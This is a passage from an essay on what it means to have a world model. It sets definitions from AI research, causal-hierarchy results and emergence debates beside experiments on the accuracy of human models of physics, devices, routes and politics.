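Intermediate cases are easy to construct. Tic-tac-toe has 549,946 sequences of moves, counting unfinished games and the empty board, but they lead to only 5,478 different boards. Suppose that an engineer starts with a table that has one row for each sequence. She merges rows that stand for the same board, one pair at a time, starting with the longest games, and makes the program step from row to row as the moves come in. After 544,468 mergers, there is one row for each board. No single merger seems to be the point at which the program stopped recalling sequences and began to keep track of the game, so the difference between the two has borderline cases. It isn't a difference in accuracy, because the program was perfect throughout, but it would show up if the engineer had left a sequence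 out. The original table would have no row for that sequence, while the merged program could usually handle it, because other sequences include the same move from the same board.

Approximation also makes having a world model a matter of degree. In an appendix, Li and colleagues accept that real networks hardly ever satisfy the equation exactly, so they ask only for a "good approximation", and what counts as good depends on the context. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) describes tests of small language models from around 2019 that read instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. A linear probe recovered the full state of a beaker about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing ever changes. Nobody has a rule for how far above 63% a network must get to count as having a world model. Li and colleagues say that a network with an approximate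 model may use it for some answers and heuristics, or rules of thumb, for others. Systems can therefore also differ in how much of their behaviour depends on a model, and a system could rely heavily on a poor one.

### Pictures of a state and simulations of change

Li and colleagues deliberately leave dynamics out of their definition of a world model, so a network could meet all their conditions without representing what will happen next. Richens and colleagues, however, define a world model by its transition probabilities. A street map is a world model only under the first definition, so researchers who use different definitions can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

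Andreas's series of a map, an orrery and a gravitational simulator has fairly clear steps. An orrery can't show what would happen if the Earth and Mars changed places unless its user takes it apart, calculates the new orbits and rebuilds it. Andreas therefore also considers how much work a model leaves to its user, and he concludes that being a model is "not just a binary thing". In 2024 he placed language models that answer straight away somewhere between maps and orreries, and thought they might rank higher with tools or room to write out intermediate steps. One reason for this placement was that researchers could edit a network's activity so that it represented Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple, but its representation of Google didn't change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else.

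An almanac with a map of the planets for each midnight of the year is an intermediate case between a single map and an orrery. It shows where Mars will be on 3 March only because somebody printed that page. A reader who wants the position at noon can take the midpoint between two midnight maps, using a simple rule for how positions change. The fewer pages the almanac has, the more positions the reader has to work out with the rule.

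Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, try to draw firmer lines. They distinguish three levels. A predictor forecasts one step ahead. A simulator strings steps together into a whole course of events, and has to pass three tests:

- Its forecasts must stay usable over many steps.
- If the agent's actions change, the forecast must change in a sensible direction.
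- The forecast must obey the laws of its subject, so that solid objects don't pass through each other.

An evolver can also revise its own model when the forecasts fail.

The first of these tests is a matter of degree. If a predictor is right 99% of the time at each step, and one error spoils everything after it, the forecast has a 0.90 probability of staying correct for ten steps and a 0.37 probability of staying correct for a hundred. Whether that is usable depends on how far ahead somebody needs to look. The test about actions comes closer to a sharp line. A recording of a drive through a city shows the same street whichever way the viewer turns the wheel, however accurate the picture is. But systems that do respond to actions can do so to different degrees.

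World Labs, a company that builds 3D environments with AI, draws a similar distinction in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). A renderer produces images for people to look at, and a simulator produces geometry and physics that other programs can use. The buildings in a rendered video may look flawless from above, but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. Yet World Labs also holds that these categories are not fundamentally separate, and its own product, Marble, outputs both images and solid shapes for a physics engine. (The company has a commercial reason to regard simulators as the most important category.)

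Chu and colleagues count a system as an evolver only if it traces a failure to its cause, keeps the correction for later use, and checks that the correction hasn't broken anything else before relying on it. The last requirement comes from software engineering, and people would often fail it. For example, a passenger who changes her mind about the Monday bus rarely checks the new belief against all her old ones.

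Chu and colleagues also distinguish adjusting a model's numbers from changing its structure. If the passenger lowers her weekday figure from 0.8 to 0.7, she adjusts a number. If she notices that rain matters and starts keeping separate figures for wet days, she changes the structure, because a single weekday figure could not capture the difference. But if her model had always included rain with a weight of zero, she could make the same discovery by adjusting that weight. Whether a revision changes the structure therefore depends on how we describe the model she started with.

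### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. For the electronic board at the bus stop, they are:

- Association, or seeing: how likely is the bus to be late, given that the board shows "delayed"? This is $P(\text{late} \mid \text{delayed})$.
- Intervention, or doing: how likely is the bus to be late if an engineer makes the board show "delayed"? This is $P(\text{late} \mid do(\text{delayed}))$.
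- Counterfactual, or imagining: the board showed "delayed" and the bus was late. Would it have been late if the board had shown "on time"?

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) presents this as a "sharp classification" in which answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. That is why the passenger couldn't use her records of the board and the buses to predict what would happen after the engineer changed the board.

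Experiments don't settle counterfactual questions either. Suppose a passenger tosses a coin each morning to choose between the bus and a taxi, and each gets her to work on time on half the days she takes it. In one possible world, traffic affects both equally, so on any given day they would both be on time or both be late. In another, roadworks alternate between their two routes, so the bus is on time exactly when the taxi would be late. If she took the bus today and was late, the taxi would also have been late in the first world but on time in the second. She makes only one trip each morning, so if she never learns how the other vehicle did, she can't find out which world she lives in, however many times she tosses the coin.

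The causal hierarchy theorem generalises these examples. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that for any causal model that answers questions about seeing, another gives the same answers to those questions but different answers about doing. The same holds between doing and imagining, with rare exceptions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states that the causal models in which a lower level determines a higher one have measure zero among all causal models. Such exceptions are possible but have probability zero, like a dart thrown at a ruler landing exactly on the 5 cm mark.

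This is the hardest of the proposed boundaries to reduce to a matter of degree, because an agent can have perfect information at one level and still be unable to answer a question at the next. But there are intermediate cases. Suppose the bus is late on 10% of days and the taxi on 1%. Even if the taxi is late only on days when the bus is late too, it would have been on time on at least 90% of the bus's late days. So there is a sharp difference between determining an answer exactly and not doing so, but information from a lower level can narrow the answer by any amount.

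*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information is needed, beyond what observation provides, to answer every question about the effects of actions. Even for simple networks of $n$ yes-or-no variables, and with unlimited observations, this extra information can grow in proportion to $n^2$, as the number of pairs of variables does. An agent could have some of this information and lack the rest. For example, a person might know exactly what happens when she presses the switch on a kettle but have no idea what happens when a central bank raises interest rates.

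The levels don't by themselves place people above language models. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) pairs the lowest level, seeing, with supervised and unsupervised learning, which includes the basic training of a language model. But *The Causal Description Gap* concludes only that learning to predict observations need not, in the worst cases, produce competence with interventions. Text also contains more than records of what people saw. It includes reports of what happened when they pressed the switch, and an engineer's note that the board merely reports delays would settle the question that the records leave open. The theorem applies equally to a person who only watches. She needs assumptions that her observations don't supply, such as the knowledge that a coin decided who took the bus, and the mathematics is the same whether she got them from experiment, a teacher or a book.

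### Using a map and making one

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding the shortest route. They agree on every question about the map, including questions about routes that the mapmaker never considered. Both then receive reports about a different environment that specify which of the 15 possible connections between six places exist. One system makes a new map, while the other keeps reasoning from the old one without a mistake. No test on the old map, however long, could have revealed this difference between them.

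Another of Wu's examples shows how hard it can be to see the difference from accuracy alone. A device may have any combination of a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and two systems start with the rule that a device belongs to a certain category if it has a trigger and a charge. They are then given a new category, whose members have a charge and either a trigger or a gate. A system that learns nothing and keeps using the old rule still classifies 14 of the 16 possible devices correctly. A system that can learn from examples needs only six well-chosen devices to work out which of Wu's six possible rules applies, and it then classifies the other ten correctly.

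Wu divides the ability to acquire a model further. One system might adopt any rule it is told in full but be unable to work one out from examples. Another might learn from examples chosen for it but waste all sixteen of its own questions on the same device. A third might learn perfectly and forget everything overnight. These abilities don't fall on a single scale, because a system can keep a model for years without being able to make one, or make an excellent model and then lose it.

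A system might be able to record changes to seven of the 15 connections but not to the other eight, so the ability to acquire models also comes in degrees. An agent may have much more or less of this ability than the accuracy of its current model would suggest.

The ability to learn would be an odd boundary for having a model, because the system that can't learn still has a map and uses it well. Marcus would have to disagree, because he requires a world model to be updatable. People can also be on either side of this boundary. Some people with severe amnesia can still find their way around the neighbourhood where they grew up, but can't learn the layout of a new one.

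For language models, the answer depends on what we count as the system. Wu points out that when training produces a model of something, this is evidence about the training process, and the finished network may not be able to build another such model. Similarly, some programs solve puzzles by having a language model propose rules and other software check them against the examples. The credit for finding the right rule belongs to the whole program, not just the language model.

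### Sudden changes during training

If a network went from having no model to having one, we might expect to see a jump in its performance. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported apparent jumps of this kind. They called an ability emergent if it is absent from smaller language models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. (This is a different sense of the word from the one Li and colleagues use.)

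Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps can come from the researchers' choice of measure. One of their cases is addition. As Quanta Magazine describes it, larger models got more and more of the digits right, although a measure that gives credit only for a perfect answer shows a leap. The arithmetic is simple. If each digit of a ten-digit answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$:

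| Chance that a digit is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 |

A model that improves steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 seems to have learned almost nothing, and one that improves from 0.8 to 0.99 seems to have suddenly learned to add.

This explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. They compared the models' performance on 12 sets of questions with their loss, which is their average error in predicting the next token. On eight sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, every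 model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%, on a geometric average.

Du and colleagues repeated the test on the exam questions with two smooth measures. The probability that the models assigned to the right answer began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, began to improve earlier, but a better score doesn't always mean that a model is better at the task. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100% to one at random has an expected score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25%, its score halves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer.

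They found a bend in the curve more than a jump. Performance is flat, then climbs gradually from a definite point. The scale of information in a thermostat has a similar shape, with a sharp lower end and a smooth rise above it.

Other researchers have found something closer to a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tests whether networks that learned addition from different random starting points can handle sums of other lengths. The results fall into separate clusters, even on a smooth measure (the largest loss on any single token of the answer), and averaging over all the networks would hide this. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several smooth measures at the same point in training. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves accepted that some real discontinuities might exist, and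 had encouraged people to look for them inside the networks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that a smooth measure isn't enough, because we also have to interpret it against what counts as mastering the task.

In grokking, a network goes from guessing to answering new questions perfectly, sometimes long after it has memorized its training examples. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that added numbers modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. As Wu recounts, they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Guessing the sums missing from a lookup table of that 30% would give the right answer less than 1% of the time, but the trained network could do sums that weren't in its training data. Nanda and colleagues found that it used a procedure based on waves, and confirmed this by disabling parts of the procedure. A network of this kind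 can therefore cross the line from looking up answers to computing them.

A sudden improvement in a network's answers needn't mean a sudden change inside it. Suppose that, for a new sum, the examples it has memorised support a wrong answer with a strength of 1, while the procedure it is learning supports the right answer with a strength that grows slowly from 0 to 2. The network will be wrong until that strength passes 1, and right from then on. A gradual change can also produce a difference as large as the one between a table of 549,946 sequences and a program that keeps track of the board. So we can't judge how different two states of a network are by how suddenly it moved from one to the other.

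### Understanding and meaning

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that none of these boundaries is the important one, because even an excellent world model wouldn't amount to understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in the input row and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, the dominoes in one particular row fall, but for 641 they stay up. A model that tracks every domino can explain this only by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall, and neither did theirs, while the explanation people want is that 641 is prime.

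Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about proofs. A mathematician can check every step of a proof without seeing why anyone would take those steps in that order, and many mathematicians are in this position with a famous one-sentence proof by Don Zagier. Following Popper, they also argue that someone who can picture electrons jumping between orbits doesn't understand Niels Bohr's theory of the atom unless she knows that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. They claim that understanding doesn't consist in having a world model, but they don't claim that machines can't understand.

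One could reply that a world model can represent more than dominoes, and could include a state for whether the number is prime. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and object that if we can add any abstraction we like, no failure of understanding could count against the theory.

We can't add states arbitrarily, as that complaint assumes, because they have to meet Li and colleagues' conditions. Researchers can test whether a network represents primality by training a simple probe, checking that the information isn't already available in the input, and changing the representation to see whether the predictions change. A network can fail that test. The added state is also useful for prediction. Someone who knows what the machine computes can predict that 642 dominoes will bring down the divisor row, because 642 is even, without following the individual dominoes. The objection therefore succeeds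 against models that track only physical objects, but not against world models in general. It is stronger for proofs, because it's much less clear what a probe for "this is the key step" should look for.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that people take on commitments when they use language with each other, but that a language model takes on none. Others can challenge what a person says, and that person bears the consequences if it turns out to be wrong. When someone converses with a model, only people decide whether an output is correct and are accountable for it, and the output has whatever standing they give it. Making the model more capable would not change this, because taking on commitments depends on having a position in a practice, and no behaviour by the system could be evidence of that. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such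 a position.

Whether a system is held to its statements may matter a great deal for who is responsible, but it doesn't determine whether the system has a world model. Suppose a bus company prints a timetable and promises a refund whenever it is wrong, and a stranger copies the timetable by hand. The copy contains the same predictions and is exactly as accurate, but the stranger owes passengers nothing if the bus is late. Similarly, the law could hold one of two identical language models to its statements and not the other. The models would then differ in legal standing, but because they are identical, either both have a world model or neither does.

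## How accurate human models of the world are

Most of the evidence about the accuracy of people's models comes from experiments on moving objects, everyday devices, routes and politics. People do very well in some of these experiments and worse than guessing in others, depending largely on how the experimenter asks them to show what they know.

### Curved tubes and cut strings

A ball that rolls out of a curved tube lying flat on a table travels in a straight line, because nothing is pushing it sideways any more. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) gave 47 students diagrams of such tubes and asked them to draw the ball's path. According to *Naive physics*, a Christian Science Monitor report from the same year, 33% of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, and 51% did for a spiral tube. Thirty-two of the 47 had taken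 at least one physics course.

Some students explained in interviews that the tube gives the ball a curving "momentum" that gradually wears off, much as medieval scholars thought a moving body carries an impetus. A student who believes this has a model of the ball, though a wrong one, with a state (how much curving momentum is left) and dynamics (it fades).

Later experiments suggest that people don't apply this theory consistently. People tend to predict a straight line when told that the drawing shows water leaving a garden hose. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at picking out the correct path when they saw the ball moving than when they saw still pictures. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* replicates the error but reports that people were more accurate when they had to catch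 a real ball coming out of a tube. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, found that preschoolers drew the path as well as college students did, and that older children did worse than both.

In *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Kevin Smith, Peter Battaglia and Edward Vul compared how well people predict, in several tasks, where the weight on a pendulum goes if someone cuts the string in mid-swing. According to *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021), people who had to draw the path did extremely poorly, and many of their drawings didn't have the right general shape. People were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight. Davis and colleagues conclude that people use a variety of mechanisms for different tasks, not one mechanism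 that contains the correct theory.

Gary Marcus and the rest of this team describe profound systematic errors as "ubiquitous" in people's physical reasoning, so he can hardly dispute the reply that people make silly errors too.

Practice with an object doesn't guarantee a good explicit theory of it. In five experiments on throwing, Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of the participants thought a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the thrower's hand, though presumably many of them could throw a ball to a friend. However, the review *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* attributes the errors about curved paths partly to the demands of the experiments, and judges people's predictions of motion to be nearly optimal for most purposes.

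### Simulating a tower of blocks

If people can place a bucket well, something in them must predict motion well. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, propose that this predictor works like the software that moves objects in a video game, and they credit Craik with the underlying idea. On their account, a person looking at a stack of dishes isn't sure exactly where each dish is, so her brain takes a plausible arrangement, applies simple physical rules over many short steps, and notes what falls. It repeats this with slightly different arrangements and bases its judgement on all the runs.

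Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each would fall. Each person rated every tower six times. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of a computer simulation in which the blocks' positions were uncertain by about a fifth of a block's shorter side and the tower might get a light tap. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For an exact simulation, with no uncertainty, it was only 0.64. People were right 66% of the time if the exact simulation's results are taken as the correct answers.

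The 0.92 measures how closely people's judgments match those of a noisy simulator, not how often they are right. The match can be close because both make the same mistakes. One tower in the experiment was delicately balanced and stood, but both people and the noisy simulation rated it among the least stable. That judgment was wrong for that tower, but it would have been right for most towers that look like it, and probably for that one too if a slammed door had shaken it. Battaglia and colleagues point out that such cases may be rare outside the laboratory, because most everyday things are clearly stable or clearly unstable.

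### Judgements that don't add up

A simulation can be inaccurate, but counting its results can't produce certain kinds of contradiction. Suppose someone imagines a scene ten times, and a ball lands on grass in four of them. The runs in which something hits the ball and it then lands on grass must be among those four. So for any events A and B,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery et al., 2020) showed that people break the rule that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Its 60 participants watched clips, less than a second long, of a cannonball flying towards a falling sphere. On average, they gave a probability of 37% that the sphere would end up on the grass. When they saw the same scenes again, they gave 45% to the cannonball hitting the sphere and the sphere then ending up on the grass. Another 180 people each answered one of three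 differently worded versions of the question, and the gap was similar, at about seven percentage points. With 100 people and three new kinds of scene, the gap ranged from about four to ten points.

In two further experiments, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019), in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, tested whether people keep track of objects and time, as a simulation must. In one, 100 people saw an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of fallen blocks, and had to say which picture showed that tower after its collapse. The wrong pictures contained the wrong blocks. People got 6.33 out of 14 right, or 45%, where guessing would give 25%. The results varied a great deal with what was wrong with the other pictures:

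| Change in the wrong pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One block has a different shape | 19% |
| One block too many | 33% |
| One block has a different colour | 40% |
| One block missing | 59% |
| Three blocks missing | 69% |

In the other experiment, 60 people watched the first two seconds of each scene and predicted what would happen. In one scene, for example, two balls rolled down separate series of ramps, and people predicted which would reach the ground first. They answered an average of 4.77 out of 12 questions correctly, which is worse than chance. The researchers had designed the scenes to mislead, so the result shows that such scenes exist, but not how often people encounter them.

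The tower result is also less clear than it seems. The standing tower stayed on the screen, so anyone could have matched the blocks one by one without simulating anything. The low scores may therefore reflect impatience as well as a lack of simulation. Nearly half of the 201 participants also didn't meet the criteria for inclusion. *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless later argued that results like these challenge the core predictions of simulation theories.

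Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, reply that people do simulate, but leave out objects that seem irrelevant. A question about the sphere and the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so some people won't imagine it. Let $s$ be the probability that a person includes the cannonball and $h$ the probability that it hits. Let $g_1$ be the probability that the sphere lands on grass after a hit, and $g_0$ the probability without one. The person's estimate for the grass is then

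$$P(\text{grass}) = s\,[h g_1 + (1-h) g_0] + (1-s)\, g_0.$$

Suppose that $h$ is 0.6, $g_1$ is 0.7 and $g_0$ is 0.1. The probability of a hit followed by grass is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. Someone who always includes the cannonball estimates the probability of grass at 0.46, which is consistent. Someone who includes it only half the time estimates 0.28, and so rates a hit followed by grass as more likely than grass alone. In this example, anyone who includes the cannonball less than about 89% of the time makes this error.

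Bass and colleagues tested their formula on 60 new people and 15 scenes. They report that the formula, with $s$ as its only adjustable number, fit people's answers very well, including in the scenes where it predicted the error would disappear. If they are right, people who make this error have a model of falling objects but use too little of it when the question doesn't remind them of the cannonball.

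This explains one error, and researchers still disagree about the rest. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in only some of the new set-ups it tested. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) combines simulation with rules of thumb, because simulation alone doesn't fully explain what people do in demanding or unfamiliar conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports no strong consensus between the two approaches.

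### Bicycles and zips

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overrate their knowledge of how things work. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films.

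These ratings measure only people's opinions of their own models. Lawson tested the models directly in *The science of cycology* (2006). She asked 81 visitors and students at the University of Liverpool to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle. She counted only errors that would seriously impair the bicycle, such as putting the chain around both wheels, since the chain would then have to stretch whenever the rider steered. In their drawings, 44% of people made at least one such error, and 40% did when they chose each of the three parts from four pictures.

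Lawson then told 94 more people to think about how a bicycle works before they drew one, and their error rates were no lower. Only 9% of 68 keen cyclists made an error in their drawings. In another test, people made fewer errors with a real bicycle in front of them, but still made some.

Lawson concludes that most people's understanding of bicycles is "sketchy and shallow", but they do know something. In the first group, 60% chose the right picture for all three parts, compared with the 1.6% expected from guessing. People also had some idea of how much they knew, since those who rated their knowledge higher made fewer errors.

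People may have these gaps partly because they seldom need to fill them. Lawson mentions Kevin O'Regan's suggestion that we use the world as an "outside memory", because we can usually find out what an object is like by looking at it. This resembles Brooks's advice to robot builders, and it works for a person standing next to her bicycle. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. A rider can know that pushing the pedals moves her forward without knowing where the chain goes. In the terms of the theorem about deep goals, she has a correct transition probability.

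### Maps that can't be drawn

In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people to indicate the direction from one city to another. People typically placed Reno, in Nevada, to the east of San Diego, in California, although Reno is further west. Stevens and Coupe proposed that people remember which state each city is in and where the states lie relative to each other, then infer the direction between the cities. California is mostly west of Nevada, so this method gives the right answer for most pairs of cities. They found similar errors with invented maps when the boundaries suggested the wrong direction. *Distortions in memory for maps* (Tversky, 1981) describes other systematic errors of this kind. For example, people remember South America as being more directly south of North America than it is.

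These errors still leave people with something like a distorted map. William Warren and colleagues published a more radical result in 2017. They had people walk through a virtual hedge maze containing two "wormholes", which carried them to another part of the maze and turned them round without any visible break. No flat map can represent such a place. The participants learned where objects were and used the wormholes when these shortened their route, without noticing that the maze was impossible. When they were then asked to walk straight to an object through open space, the wormholes shifted their directions by around 40 degrees on average, and they reversed the order of some neighbouring objects.

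Warren and colleagues conclude that people store a network of places joined by paths, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle at each junction, rather than a single consistent map. People can use such a network to find detours and approximate shortcuts even if its lengths and angles contradict one another. So a person's model can get her to work every day even though it couldn't correctly describe any possible town on flat ground. Neither a score for accuracy along the paths she uses nor a test of consistency would show both that the network is useful and that it contradicts itself.

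### Having a model and using it

A person may also have a good model and act without using it. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed the two-step task, published in 2011, to separate planning from habit. The player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. On either screen, the player makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

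Suppose that she chooses A, happens to land on blue, and wins. A player who works by habit repeats what was rewarded and chooses A again. A player who plans reasons that blue is now worth more, and that B is the better way to get there. If the best option has a 0.6 chance of winning on blue and 0.4 on pink, her values are

$$\begin{aligned} V(A) &= 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.46, \\ V(B) &= 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.54. \end{aligned}$$

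The 17 people whom Daw and colleagues tested seemed to use both habit and planning. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, as expected from habit, but this effect was weaker when the win followed an unusual transition, as expected from planning.

For several years, psychologists took this as evidence that people consult a model only part of the time. But in 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that people who received more detailed instructions made choices that were almost entirely planned. They also showed that a player who always plans but misunderstands the game can appear to mix planning with habit, and that many participants had misunderstood it. People who seemed not to be using a model may often have been using a wrong one, and it is hard to tell which from their choices alone.

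The successor representation is a method between habit and planning. Instead of storing which state follows which, the agent stores a table $M(s, s')$ of how often it can expect to visit each state $s'$ after starting from $s$, with later visits counting for less. The value of $s$ is then

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s')\, R(s'),$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward in $s'$. This saves the agent from having to simulate anything, but the table goes out of date when the routes change.

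In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people rely on a successor representation, a stored table of the states that each state leads to. In their design, state 1 leads through 3 to 5, and state 2 leads through 4 to 6. Suppose that 5 gives a reward of 10 and 6 gives a reward of 1, so people learn to prefer state 1. The experimenters then change either the rewards or the routes, and people discover the change by starting from 3 or 4, never from 1 or 2. If the experimenters swap the rewards, a person with a successor representation immediately prefers state 2, because her table still links 2 to 6, which now gives 10. If they make 3 lead to 6 and 4 lead to 5, her table still links 1 to 5, so she wrongly continues to prefer 1. A planner would adapt equally well to both changes, and a person who acted from habit would adapt to neither. The participants adapted to both, but better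 to the change in rewards, which suggests that they combined a stored table with some planning.

### Do political opinions hang together?

Scott Alexander's claim that lots of people lack world models is more about opinions than moving objects. He uses the Lenin hoax to suggest that most opinions depend on what other people would think. If so, we should expect those opinions to be unstable and only loosely connected to each other.

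In 1964, Philip Converse estimated from long interviews with American voters that about 2.5% of the public judged parties and candidates by an abstract standard such as liberalism, and that another 9% used such ideas without relying on them much. Interviewers also asked the same people the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If opinions changed gradually, answers four years apart should agree less than answers two years apart. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers agreed about equally well over both intervals. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on the issue and the rest answered almost at random.

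Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the same pattern appears if everybody has a stable opinion but the questions measure it badly. Random error lowers the agreement between any two surveys by the same amount, however far apart they are. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported him by averaging each person's answers to many related questions, so that the errors would partly cancel out. The averages were far more stable than the single answers. The arithmetic is powerful. If two answers to one question have a correlation of 0.4 purely because of random error, then the averages of ten such questions have a correlation of

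$$\frac{10 \times 0.4}{1 + 9 \times 0.4} \approx 0.87.$$

But an average over ten economic questions measures a general leaning to the left or right, and a person could have a very stable leaning without a settled opinion about who should own power stations. In 2019, Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney used surveys from the United States and Britain to show that people mainly have stable views on an issue when they know which party holds which position and agree with their own party. On many issues, only about 20 to 40% of Americans had stable views.

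This is good evidence for part of what Alexander says. Knowing who else holds an opinion seems to do more to keep it stable than knowing what the policy would do. However, someone who knows which positions go together has an accurate model of the parties. People without stable views lack that model, at least for the issue in question.

### Knowing what others know

Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Nathaniel Rabb argue that this kind of borrowing is normal. In 2016, Sloman and Rabb told people about invented discoveries, such as a rock that glows without a light source. Some read that scientists had fully explained the rock, and others read that nobody had explained it yet. Neither group learned anything about the explanation, but the first group rated their own understanding of the rock higher. The effect disappeared when people read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret.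 People seem to count knowledge as partly theirs if they have access to it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay from 2026, suggests something similar about facts that people could look up or ask an AI about, and predicts that the illusion will grow as access becomes easier.

In 2013, Fernbach, Sloman and two colleagues applied Rozenblit and Keil's method to politics. When they asked people to explain step by step how a policy would work, people lowered their ratings of their understanding and then took less extreme positions. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three attempts to repeat the experiment. People again lowered their ratings, but their positions didn't become more moderate. If someone's position doesn't change when she discovers that she can't explain the policy, the position probably wasn't based on an explanation.

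An international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, compares confidence with knowledge. More than 70% of respondents initially said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% could identify the account scientists accept. Each question had three options, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. A similar proportion said they could explain healthy nutrition, and at least 63% identified the correct account.

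People who rely on others still need some model of the world, because deciding whom to rely on requires predictions about people. Even small children make such predictions. In experiments by Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris, preschoolers who had watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly preferred to learn new words from the first. A person who trusts engineers about bridges but not about wine has at least a rough model of what engineers know. Someone who would believe any official on any subject has a much poorer model. Alexander's story about the party delegation would be an example of this if it were true.

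### Beliefs that people don't act on

Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier question whether the beliefs people profess are good evidence of their models of the world. Sperber distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which people use freely in reasoning and action, from reflective ones, which they endorse but keep apart from most of what they do. Mercier's examples include a 1969 rumour in the French city of Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were abducting young women from fitting rooms. Many people repeated the rumour and some stared at the shops, but hardly any acted as they would have if they had known of a real abduction. In 2016, large numbers of Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive. One man went there with a gun, while others left bad reviews.

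A person who really expected to find captive children would be unlikely to respond with a one-star rating. Her rating suggests that the model she uses to get around the city contains an ordinary pizzeria, and that she made the statement for some other reason, such as to show whose side she was on. The armed man shows that a few people do connect such a claim to their other beliefs. For everyone else, the absurdity of the claim is weak evidence that they have a bad model of restaurants, and even weaker evidence that they have none. The same caution applies to viewers who told someone in 1991 that Lenin was a mushroom.

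This makes Alexander's claim harder to test. If people often say things that their model doesn't support, a list of strange opinions can't show how many people lack a model. Actions are better evidence, but people never get a chance to act on most of their political opinions.

### How well people know other people

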